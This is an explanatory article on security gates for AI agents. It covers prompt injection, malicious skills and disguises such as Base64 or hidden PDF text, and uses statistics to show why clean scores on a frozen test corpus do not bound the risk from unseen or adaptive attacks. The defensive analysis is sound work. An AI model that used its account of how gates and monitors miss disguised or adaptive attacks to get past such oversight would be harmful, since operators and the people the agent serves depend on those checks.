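# Unseen and adaptive attacks on AI agent security gates: the risk a frozen test corpus leaves, and the routing controls that limit it

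## What is an agent security gate, and what does a frozen corpus measure?

An agent security gate is a software checkpoint that inspects what an AI agent reads, installs or is about to do, and returns a verdict before any of it takes effect. The verdict is usually to allow, allow with a warning, block, or hold for a person to review. Agents need these checkpoints because they can delete files or send money after misreading a message, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad paragraph. Developers commonly judge a gate by running it on a frozen corpus, a fixed set of test cases with known right answers that they reuse unchanged for each new version.

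Suppose a furniture shop runs an office agent, which is a large language model connected to the support mailbox, the order records and a payment interface. The model can use these only by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "refund 80 euros on order 4471 to the card that paid", which ordinary software then carries out. Typically, a customer writes that a chair arrived with a broken leg, and the agent looks up the order and refunds the money.

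The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, so a dishonest sender can write sentences meant for the agent, such as telling it to refund some other order to an account the sender chooses. Planting instructions in content that an agent will read is called prompt injection. It helps to mark the email as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. But *Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, points out that this marking is also text in the same context as the hostile email, and the model may fail to keep the two apart.

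The shop can also extend the agent with a skill, such as one for handling returns. A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts. *SkillScreen* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious skills, divides a skill into a header with its name and when to use it, a body of instructions that may include commands, and further files that the agent can load as it works. An attacker who supplied a malicious returns skill would not need to send a hostile email, because the shop would have installed the attacker's instructions itself.

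### Three places for a gate

A gate can inspect incoming content, a skill at installation, or a proposed action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that inspects incoming content and proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when the content resembles a hijacking attempt. A separate model then classifies the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive rationale might sway it. In the shop, the probe would scan the customer's email and the classifier would receive only the refund request.

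Skill registries handle security checks at installation. OpenClaw, an agent project with a public registry called ClawHub, sends each published skill to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where a language model analyses the whole package. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily. OpenClaw tells users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. Other scanners use a wider mix of detectors. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes one from Cisco that combines fixed rules, code inspection and data-flow tracing with an optional judgment by a model.

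Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, argue against ranking these gates by accuracy, because a registry scan checks whether a skill is malicious, while an action gate checks whether this operator permits this action on this machine now. Their example is a skill whose documentation has the agent download and run a company's installer in one step. Every scanner correctly rated the skill clean, yet many operators would forbid an unattended agent to do this. Taneja and Weber work for a company that sells an action gate, but the distinction does not depend on its product.

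### One refund through the gate

Suppose the office agent has received the hostile email and now proposes to refund 900 euros on order 3120 to an unfamiliar bank account, with scrambled letters in the note field.

The gate first converts the request to one standard form, which is called canonicalisation. It decodes the note and strips the spaces from the account number, so that later checks need to recognise only one version of each. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source action gate that does this for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Its normaliser applies nine kinds of text rewriting, such as filling in variables and joining words that someone has split with quotation marks. It never runs the command to find out what it does, because that could do what the attacker wanted. The gate checks every rewritten version and adopts the most severe verdict,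 so an extra decoding step cannot hide a danger found in another version.

The detectors come next, which are either fixed rules or models. For the refund, a rule could compare the receiving account with the one that paid for the order, and a model could judge whether the decoded note reads like an instruction to the agent. AgentTrust has 42 patterns for risky features and 170 rules, and can optionally use a language model to judge ambiguous cases.

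The gate combines the findings into a verdict. AgentTrust returns "review" if one of its components fails. By default, it returns "allow" if no rule matches and no pattern fires, but the operator can choose a stricter setting. An attack that no rule describes therefore gets the same verdict as a harmless action.

A routing control is the rule that determines, after the gate's verdict, whether an action is executed, executed with restrictions, quarantined, sent to a human for review or refused, and with what authority it may proceed. In the shop, "review" could mean that the 900 euros are held until the bookkeeper has opened the request. When the auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the model and calls in a person. Residual risk is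 the expected harm that remains after the gate and the routing controls have been applied.

### How Canary combines its detectors

GitHub Next built Canary to read untrusted material, such as a software update or a message thread, before a more capable agent does. A written policy defines what counts as harm for each task. For example, an update might contain both a note telling automated reviewers to call the update safe and a new script that runs on installation. The note is the harmful part under Canary's prompt-injection policy, and the script is the harmful part under its malicious-package policy.

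A quick pre-check can block obvious cases. If it doesn't block the material, three language models acting as detectors read it separately. They have no tools and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless", so a text that deceives one of them can cause only one wrong vote. A coordinating program checks the format of the answers and counts them.

Canary follows any two matching votes from its three detectors, so two votes of "harmless" let the material through even if the third detector objects. Blocking on any single objection would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. If the votes split one each way and the third answer is missing or malformed, Canary blocks the material. GitHub Next reasons that a wrongly blocked item can wait in quarantine or go to a person, whereas a wrongly admitted one may reach a far more capable system. This default handles uncertainty that shows up in the votes,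 but if two detectors confidently mistake harmful material for harmless, Canary lets it through.

### Families of attack and families of disguise

Engineers write detectors to look for particular kinds of evidence, such as destructive commands, text that looks like a password or access key, or encoded text. A detection family is a group of attacks that can be detected from the same kind of evidence.

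An obfuscation family is one way of disguising content, and it cuts across the first grouping, because an attacker can disguise a destructive command and a stolen password by the same method. A harmless sentence shows how little the meaning constrains the form:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Lunch is at noon |
| Base64, a common encoding of data as letters and digits | THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbg== |
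| Hexadecimal character codes | 4c 75 6e 63 68 20 69 73 20 61 74 20 6e 6f 6f 6e |
| Each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet | Yhapu vf ng abba |
| Reversed | noon ta si hcnuL |

A rule that searches for the word "lunch" finds it only in the first row. Each disguise also has variants. An attacker can shift letters by any distance from 1 to 25, apply Base64 twice, or shift the letters and then encode them. A gate that undoes the 13-place shift may still fail on the other 24 shifts. An unseen family is a detection or obfuscation family that is missing both from the gate's rules or training data and from the corpus that tests it.

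### Building and scoring a frozen corpus

Each test case pairs an item for the gate to inspect with the verdict it should return. Yang's main corpus for AgentTrust has 300 proposed actions, fifty in each of six categories such as credential exposure and file operations. Yang designed the cases to resemble harmless or harmful counterparts closely, so that matching keywords would not be enough to judge them. For instance, the gate should allow an agent to read a project's introductory file but warn when it tries to read the file that stores the project's secrets.

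Corpora differ in how their cases are labelled. Yang assigned the labels from a written rubric. For the corpus in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills found in public registries, two researchers independently read the code of 150 supposedly benign skills and ran each in an isolated environment, then replaced 12 on which they disagreed. The 150 malicious skills came from a pool of 157 whose harmful behaviour the study had confirmed by running them. For a third corpus, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), an outside annotator relabelled the 224 original cases without seeing the existing labels, and only cases on which the two labels agreed were kept. This makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes cases that people find hard, so a score on the remaining cases measures how well the gate handles fairly clear ones.

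The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the gate fails to stop, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. GitHub Next tested Canary on 400 sets of changes to software packages and 190 conversations. Half of these 590 inputs were harmful and half were harmless. The harmless conversations were copies of attacked ones with the injected text removed.

| Detectors | Harmful cases missed, of 295 | Miss rate | Harmless cases blocked, of 295 | False alarm rate |
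|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expensive model | 3 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Three cheaper models | 4 | 1.4% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Three models, one of them cheaper still | 4 | 1.4% | 3 | 1.0% |

For the second row, 4 ÷ 295 gives 1.4%. Accuracy for the same row is 586 ÷ 590, or 99.3%. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, and it depends on the even split between harmful and harmless cases, which the shop's mailbox doesn't have. If the mailbox received 10,000 honest emails a month, a false alarm rate of 1.0% would quarantine about 100 of them.

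The miss rate also differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve their harmful goal against the whole system. A malicious email may get past the gate and still fail because the payment interface rejects payments to unknown accounts.

A gate's miss rate depends on how "review" verdicts are counted. In AgentTrust's scoring, an action labelled "block" counts as missed if the gate returns "allow" or "warn", and as caught if it returns "review". Counting "review" as a catch is fair if someone reads the queue of referred actions. In *Evaluate the Stack*, Yang measured a 174-rule gate together with four model judges. One judge returned "review" on 47 of 560 actions that called for blocking. The same answers gave that judge a miss rate of 1.4% with those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% with them counted as misses.

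### Same cases, or same verdicts?

People call a test of this kind deterministic, which can mean that the corpus contains the same cases on every run or that the gate returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same case. Freezing the corpus guarantees only that the cases stay the same.

Fixed rules can make a gate's classifications repeatable. Taneja and Weber ran 200 commands through their rule-based classifier in two installations with different histories, and all 200 got the same class in both. They claim this only within a single release, because rule changes altered some classifications between releases. Repeatable classifications can still be wrong, and a gate whose fixed rules miss an attack will miss it every time.

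Model judges offer a weaker guarantee of repeatable results. Yang ran AgentTrust's optional judge at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, but noted that the provider still did not promise identical results. In the four-judge study, the provider ran 50 of one judge's 112 batches of cases on a different model version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had served each call. Without that record, a developer could see the score change on the same corpus and gate without knowing why.

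### What the corpus is good for

Frozen corpora are useful in ordinary engineering because they catch regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Taneja and Weber found three in a row in their rule for spotting code that is downloaded and immediately run. The rule's pattern was so loose that a web address in the documentation could trigger it even when hundreds of characters separated the address from a harmless installation command. Only a rerun on skills already rated clean exposed the false alarms.

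Frozen corpora also make versions comparable. Yang ran older releases of AgentTrust on the current 300 cases with the same labels, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. If the cases had changed along with the rules, nobody could have told how much of that gain came from the gate. When developers publish the cases, labels and scripts, as Yang did, outsiders can repeat the test, dispute a label or test another gate on the same cases.

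All of these uses concern cases that somebody has already collected. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but notes that the skills were synthetic and that skills from real installations would be a harder test. When Yang switched off AgentTrust's normaliser, the miss rate on the 300-case corpus stayed at 5.4%, because few of those cases involved disguised commands. A developer with only that corpus could have concluded that the normaliser was unnecessary. On a second corpus of 630 cases, about 95 of them disguised, switching it off raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 15.7%.

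Yang had a second corpus to consult, but no corpus contains the unseen attack families. An adaptive adversary knows or observes how the gate behaves and changes the attack accordingly, which a frozen corpus cannot do. It is therefore unclear whether a good score on the collected cases predicts how the gate will perform against attacks outside them.

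## Why does a clean score on a frozen corpus not bound the risk?

Suppose the furniture shop's developer tests its gate on 600 attacks, 100 from each of six families, and the gate stops every one. This corpus has the same layout as Yang's main corpus for AgentTrust but is twice as large. The perfect score supports a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet, provided they resemble the 600 in a precise sense. The claim weakens when the attacker can influence which attacks the gate receives, and the score supports no claim about attacks from a family missing from the corpus.

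### What 600 clean cases establish

An imperfect gate can pass the test by luck. Let p be its true miss rate, and suppose the test cases are independent random draws from the attacks it will face. The gate then stops each case with probability 1 − p and all 600 with probability (1 − p)^600.

| True miss rate | Chance of a clean run on 600 cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 54.9% |
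| 0.01% | 94.2% |

A developer who wants 95% confidence rules out every miss rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^600 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of p = 0.498%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate after n trials without the event is about 3/n, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty, not that this gate has a 95% chance of missing fewer than 0.5% of attacks.

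Doctors needed this rule long before AI developers did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note addressed to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths, points out that a complication missing from a series can still happen. The same reasoning applies when a test records a few misses, although the calculation is different. For example, Canary's 4 misses in 295 harmful cases give an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate, roughly twice the observed 1.4%.

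The bound assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the attacks that will arrive. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some further assumption links the test distribution to the real one. A gate might fail only on one sort of attack, which makes up almost none of the test distribution and almost all of the real one. It would very probably pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use.

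The developer in the example collected 100 attacks from each of the six families instead of drawing them from real traffic. The 0.5% bound still holds for the average over the families if the cases are random draws within each family and real attacks come from the families in equal shares, but the shop has no guarantee of equal shares.

Even where the bound holds, it limits the rate of missed attacks, not the loss they cause. At 2,000 attacks a year, a miss rate of 0.5% means ten get through, and missing a fraudulent refund of 20 euros affects the score as much as missing one of 20,000.

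### Running the same test again

Rerunning the corpus every night adds no evidence about other attacks if the gate is deterministic and nobody has changed it. The gate will return the same results each time, so the reruns only confirm that the software still works. Ten nights produce 6,000 passes, but the developer can't apply the rule of three to that total and claim a bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

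Kaur corrects for correlated test results with a formula from survey statistics. If test cases come in clusters of size m, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the developer divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Running 600 cases ten times each with identical results gives m = 10 and ρ = 1, so the 6,000 passes count as 600.

The same correction applies to cases that are merely similar. This problem is more common because developers often produce test attacks by rewording a few templates. With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 600 cases then count as about 176 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to roughly 1.7%. Kaur calls this substitution a first approximation, but under every method, positive correlation makes a clean run more likely to occur by luck.

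If the gate contains a model whose answers vary, reruns can reveal a case that the gate usually stops but sometimes misses. The developer must then say whether the miss rate counts cases or runs. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card doesn't give the number of those responses that were harmful, even though users receive individual responses.

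### When the attacker chooses among the six families

The average miss rate across attack families reflects the shop's risk only if the attacker picks families at random. Suppose the gate misses 2.4% of attacks in one family and none in the other five. Its average miss rate is 0.4%, which is under the bound, and the gate has about a 9% chance of a clean run. An attacker who uses only the weak family succeeds 2.4% of the time, six times the average.

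The developer therefore needs a bound for each family, and each family has only 100 cases. For a single family, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a bound of 2.95%. But each of the six bounds can have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer allows each bound a 0.05/6, or 0.83%, chance of being wrong. The zero-event formula works at any error level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends using that flexibility in small medical trials. Here the formula gives 1 − (0.05/6)^(1/100), or about 4.7% for each family.

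That correction is somewhat conservative because it makes all six bounds hold at once, whatever the results turn out to be. A developer who had committed in advance to publishing a single ceiling for the weakest family could state 2.95%, since only that family's bound has to be right. With either method, the attacker's freedom to choose a family raises the bound to between six and nine times the original 0.5%, even with no new misses. To bring the simultaneous bound back down to 0.5%, the developer would need about 5,700 clean cases instead of 600.

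### Attacks from outside the corpus

Now let a share u of the attacks come from families that the corpus doesn't contain. The developer has no draws from those families, so nothing excludes a gate that misses all of them. If the mix of covered attacks stays the same, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is

(1 − u) × 0.5% + u × 100%.

| Share from unseen families (u) | Upper bound on the miss rate |
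|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10.45% |
| 50% | 50.25% |
| 100% | 100%, which is no bound |

A 100% score on a frozen corpus does not predict how well a gate will detect unseen attacks. The gate may well stop some disguises that its author never considered. Developers can measure how far detection falls on unseen encodings, but not with a corpus that contains none.

Adding more cases from the same six families barely lowers the overall bound. If the developer collected 60,000 attacks from these families, a hundred times as many, and the gate stopped them all, the bound on covered attacks would fall to 0.005%, but the overall bound at u = 10% would fall only from 10.45% to just over 10.00%. Nearly all of the overall bound comes from u, which the extra cases don't reduce.

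The attacker sets u, whereas in most engineering it would be a property of the surroundings. A bridge designer can ask how often a wind stronger than any on record will blow, and the wind doesn't respond to the design. But an attacker whose familiar disguises all fail has every reason to try an unfamiliar one, and after the first success has no reason to use anything else. A weighted average that assumes u is 1% or 10% therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt to what the gate blocks.

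### Replay

Attackers don't need an unseen attack family if they can find one attack in a familiar family that the gate misses. A deterministic gate gives the same input the same verdict every time, so an attack that gets through once will get through again, and whoever finds it can reuse, sell or publish it.

Suppose the gate misses one in 1,000 of the attacks someone might write. An attacker who tries them at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works. Reusing that attack then succeeds 100% of the time, even though the gate still misses only 0.1% of all possible attacks. The 600-case test would probably not have revealed this weakness, because a gate with that miss rate has a 55% chance of a clean run.

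For a gate whose verdicts vary, the arithmetic of repetition is different. If each try gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.5%:

| Tries (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 600 | 95.1% |

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of gates for tool-using agents, Ray (2026) derives this formula for a run of harmful actions. It applies only to gates that draw fresh randomness at every step, a condition that real model judges fit poorly. If a certain phrase causes a judge to err, it will probably do so on the next try too, so the gate behaves more like a deterministic one.

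A gate with an average miss rate of 0.5% might always miss the same one in 200 attacks, or it might miss every attack 0.5% of the time. Neither kind of gate is safe against unlimited attempts. With the second kind, no attack works reliably, but any blocked attack may get through on a retry. Limiting attempts protects the defender more than either design does. If each try independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is only about 1.5%, which supports rules such as Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row.

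### Miss rates too small to test for

Attackers can reliably repeat a rare miss by replaying it, so developers want to rule out even very small miss rates. Kaur calculates how small a rate a test of limited size can rule out. The analysis concerns tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model, but the mathematics also applies to missed attacks.

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is p, or that it is some fraction r of p. With r = 0.5, a clean run of n cases multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n. For 600 cases and p = 1%, this factor is 0.05, so a clean run cuts those odds about twentyfold. For p = 0.1% the factor is 0.74, and for p = 0.01% it is 0.97, so 600 clean cases are only weak evidence about whether a gate misses one attack in 10,000 or half that many.

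Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable harm rate. If a clean result must multiply the odds by τ or less, and the tester can run at most N cases, the harm rate must exceed roughly −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 600 cases, even halving the odds requires a harm rate above 0.23%. With 100,000 cases, the limit is about 0.0014%, or one attack in 72,000. Kaur proves that below the limit, no clean result from N or fewer cases can reduce the odds by the required amount, however varied the cases are.

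The theorem assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as harm. A stricter rule that also counts borderline results raises the harm rate, possibly above the limit. Kaur also derives the standard τ from the stakes. An operator who starts from even odds and considers wrongly approving a system a hundred times as bad as delaying one needlessly needs the odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean cases at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

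Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, and for common failures the defence succeeds. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 458 cases cuts the odds of a bad system tenfold, and the shop has 600 cases. For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish bad systems from acceptable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled team would break a bad system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark cases at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign counts as one trial however many probes it contains, because the team chooses each probe based on the result of the last.

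### The price of missing nothing

The developer might try to get around this statistical limit by making the gate strict enough to miss nothing. Ray calculates the downside of doing this when a gate decides from a score, such as a model judge's rating of how suspicious an action looks.

Suppose 60% of the shop's honest refunds score 1, 30% score 2 and 10% score 3, while attacks score anywhere from 3 to 10. A gate that must stop every attack has to block scores of 3 and above, which also blocks 10% of the honest refunds. If attackers learn to word some requests so that they score 2, the gate has to block those too, and it then blocks 40% of the honest refunds. If some attacks score 1, it has to block every request.

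Ray's theorem states that, for any distribution of scores, a gate that misses no attacks has a false alarm rate of at least 1 minus the largest share of harmless actions whose scores attacks have zero probability of receiving. This minimum is 100% exactly when that share is zero. Even if attacks beat the gate at its present threshold, many harmless actions may still have scores that no attack receives, so the share may be above zero. The theorem covers one stated distribution of attacks, and Ray distinguishes it from a guarantee against every conceivable attack.

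Ray's experiments show that even a modest limit on missed attacks can lead a judge to block most harmless texts. They tested 23 model judges on 132 short texts, 35 of which were attack goals. A calibration method used known attacks to set the blocking threshold so that the expected miss rate on new attacks stayed below a target. With a 5% target, every judge blocked every text. With a 10% target, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks and blocked 78% of harmless texts. The 5% result is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. Such methods add one imaginary miss as a precaution, and with half of the 35 attacks available for calibration, that miss alone puts the estimated miss rate above 5%.

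This calibration's guarantee holds only if new attacks are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. Ray notes that it no longer holds when an adversary changes what the judge reads, and that a developer can restore it only with a verified limit on how much such changes raise the miss rate. The method therefore needs the same premise as the rule of three.

Ray proves that no rule or combination of rules built on the same information can beat the best available trade-off between misses and false alarms, but richer information may improve it. For example, the shop's gate can check whether the receiving account paid for the order, and the wording of the email cannot change the result. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents themselves. Its example is an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client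 has been waiting since Monday. The claim may be true or invented, and an agent that cannot verify it has to treat both cases alike. The paper predicts that a fully autonomous agent will always comply too readily or too seldom, though it does not call defence futile.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that no detector can identify viruses perfectly by examining code. It defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, D. An opponent can then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". D is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if D answers "virus" and infects other programs if D answers "not a virus". Perfect detection is therefore undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every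 possible program.

The proof shows that every detector fails on at least one program, but not how often anyone would meet such a program. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could still be right nearly all of the time. A detector can also avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by allowing everything.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply the argument to language models. They prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists only when an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. For other policies, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and every guard that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They add that this sets no minimum on the average error, because the misjudged texts may together be so improbable that no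 user ever sees one. They recommend that policies about meaning or effects state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected adversary.

A gate can enforce some policies perfectly, such as "Refund only the account that paid", provided that every refund passes through the gate and the gate can stop it. For this reason, Amer and colleagues prefer controlling an agent's actions at the system's boundary to judging the text that requests them.

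The problem with the shop's 600 clean cases is that nobody sampled them from future attacks, which would be true even if virus detection were decidable. Undecidability is therefore a poor reason to distrust them, since they were never a claim of perfection. Another observation in the same text by Cohen is more relevant to frozen corpora. He notes that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and for any particular scheme, some virus can evade it. In his example, a scanner recognises a virus by the number in its first line, and the attacker changes the number. Cohen concluded that defenders might accept some false alarms and some misses in order to catch a large number of viruses.

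### Does a large, varied corpus stand in for real traffic?

Developers can reply that a large and varied enough corpus is close to real traffic, so u is small in practice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which they are right. If a developer tests an AI system on random samples of its future tasks, the paper bounds the probability that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not seen before.

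The idea comes from ecology, where a naturalist may want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. If a random sample of 2,000 attacks from the shop's traffic includes 30 that are each the only example of their family, the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. This is an estimate of u, which the frozen corpus could not supply.

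Li and colleagues turn the idea into an upper bound that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and uses it to decide when to stop. An ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking it and stops once it is low enough. They also show that no useful bound exists without data, because there is always some distribution with so many rare failures that the chance of meeting a new one stays close to 100%.

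The guarantee comes from random sampling, so size and variety do not meet these conditions on their own. No family appears exactly once in the 600-case corpus, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case comes from an unseen family would be zero. That estimate is meaningless because the developer chose the six families and the number of cases in each. Li and colleagues extend their method to test samples that differ from the deployment distribution, and to automatic labels that are sometimes wrong. The second extension matters for a gate because unnoticed attacks appear in the log as harmless actions.

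Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries were ordinary use, and attack prompts should look different from ordinary use, so the result does not show whether the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur could not test that because no large public collection of real attack traffic is known to exist.

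The reply therefore works best where nobody adjusts to the gate. This is true of an agent's own mistakes and of mass-mailed attacks whose senders never learn what happened to them at one furniture shop. If the developer samples such traffic at random and keeps sampling as it drifts, the bounds roughly hold. But Li and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of tasks, and an attacker who wants this shop's refunds changes the distribution whenever the gate blocks an attempt. Such an attacker may also stay dormant until testing ends, in which case even a perfectly random sample of the test-period traffic contains no trace of the attack. Singh (2026) analyses this case in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

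## What happens on cases and encodings the gate's author did not foresee?

A gate usually stops fewer attacks when someone other than its author writes them, even if the attackers don't adapt to its verdicts. Some of these attacks use methods the author never considered. Others are familiar attacks encoded in a way that the agent can decode but the gate can't. The size of the drop depends largely on how similar the new attacks are to the ones the author expected.

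### The same gate on someone else's cases

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes Runtime Assurance Contracts, under which an agent may act only if every mandatory check passes. The main experiment applied this rule to a gate on file changes that a programming agent proposes. One check confines the agent to permitted folders, another looks for passwords and access keys in the new text, and a third requires a person to review changes that would weaken the project's automated tests before they can go through.

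Zabolotnii's own corpus had 87 faulty changes, each using a different mechanism, and 87 harmless ones. The gate admitted 7 of the faulty changes on the first run and none after Zabolotnii added general rules to close the gaps. If the 87 faulty changes had been random draws and the gate had not been repaired on them, the second result would have put the miss rate below about 3.4%.

OpenAI's gpt-5.5 wrote a second corpus of 79 faulty changes and 45 harmless ones. It had only the policy and a public description of the three checks, and did not see the gate, the earlier cases or any results. The gate admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes (44%) and wrongly refused one harmless change.

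Zabolotnii went through all 35. Two got through because of a flaw in the test setup. Eleven contained placeholder keys of the kind that appear in documentation, which the gate ignores on purpose. Six weakened a test in a way that Zabolotnii had left to a separate tool, which the experiment did not include. The other 16 were faults that the three checks should have caught:

- seven real-looking credentials in places the gate did not search properly, such as inside a connection address or split across several lines;
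- eight changes that stopped tests from running without editing the tests in the usual way;
- one file path with unusual Unicode characters.

The checks missed 26% of the 62 faults that fell within their stated job (95% interval 17% to 38%). An operator might reasonably also count the six weakened tests, since they do the same damage whichever tool should have caught them. If only the placeholder keys are excluded, the checks missed 22 of 68 faults, or 32%.

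A different way of combining the checks would not have helped. Zabolotnii also tried a weighted risk score, tuned with hindsight, and it admitted the same 35 faults. Both methods used the same detectors, so neither could act on a fault that no detector had flagged.

The second corpus is limited because it reflects one AI model's ideas about what could go wrong, not a sample of real attacks, and includes each mechanism only once. The author's corpus had a worse problem at first. An early version of the paper reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near copies, with one template per class repeated twenty times.

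Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a steeper fall for a single detector. It looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a document, on the theory that planted instructions will read differently from the text around them. Munirathinam scores it by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really contain an attack, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

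F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The detector scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark built with knowledge of what the detector measures. Munirathinam then generated 50 business documents, 30 of them with planted instructions in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The detector caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 clean documents, so its F1 was 0.000. The attacks in the original benchmark were commands in capital letters amid ordinary business prose, and the detector's threshold suited that contrast.

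All 30 attacks in the new set were camouflaged in this way, so the zero applies only to this kind of attack and doesn't estimate the share of real attacks that would get through. The complete engine, which includes other detectors, caught 22 of the 30. It stopped all 18 attempts to steal data, change the agent's role or misuse its tools, but only one of six requests to reveal the agent's hidden instructions. Those six read most like legitimate operator requests.

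Munirathinam also ran the engine's keyword rules on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that were not used to design the rules. The rules caught 63% overall. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of the planted instructions that resembled normal requests. The same rules would have scored higher overall on a collection with more of the open attacks.

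### What the gate inspects and what the agent recovers

A disguise works when the gate checks only the disguised text but the agent, or a program it calls, can recover the original. Suppose a dishonest customer of the furniture shop puts an instruction in the note field in Base64. A keyword rule misses the instruction, so the gate approves the note. The agent's language model may well be able to read Base64, because encoded text is common in the training data of such models. A script that the agent calls could also decode it.

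Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on any detector that sees content in only one form. Their subject is an attack that divides a harmful program among the messages of several agents, so that each message looks harmless and the last agent puts the program together. For a detector that judges one message at a time,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV,

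where TV is the total variation distance between attack messages and harmless ones, in the form that the detector sees. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of message assign to any set of observations. It is 0 if they look statistically identical and 1 if they never look alike.

If the distance is 0.03 and the operator tolerates a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 4% of the attacks. As with the score-based gates that Ray analysed, only different information, such as the assembled program, can raise that limit.

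This limit is severe only when the disguised content resembles ordinary content. A gate could stop a Base64 string in a note about a broken chair without decoding it, because the string is out of place there. The same string would look normal in a field that usually holds encoded attachments.

Extracting text from a file can remove the evidence that makes an instruction suspicious before the gate checks it. A PDF can contain text that a person never sees because it is white, tiny or beyond the edge of the page. Extraction software still passes that text to the agent, as plain text that looks like any other sentence. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) built 29,322 test PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injections, received only the extracted text and caught 25.2% of the injected files in the held-out test set.

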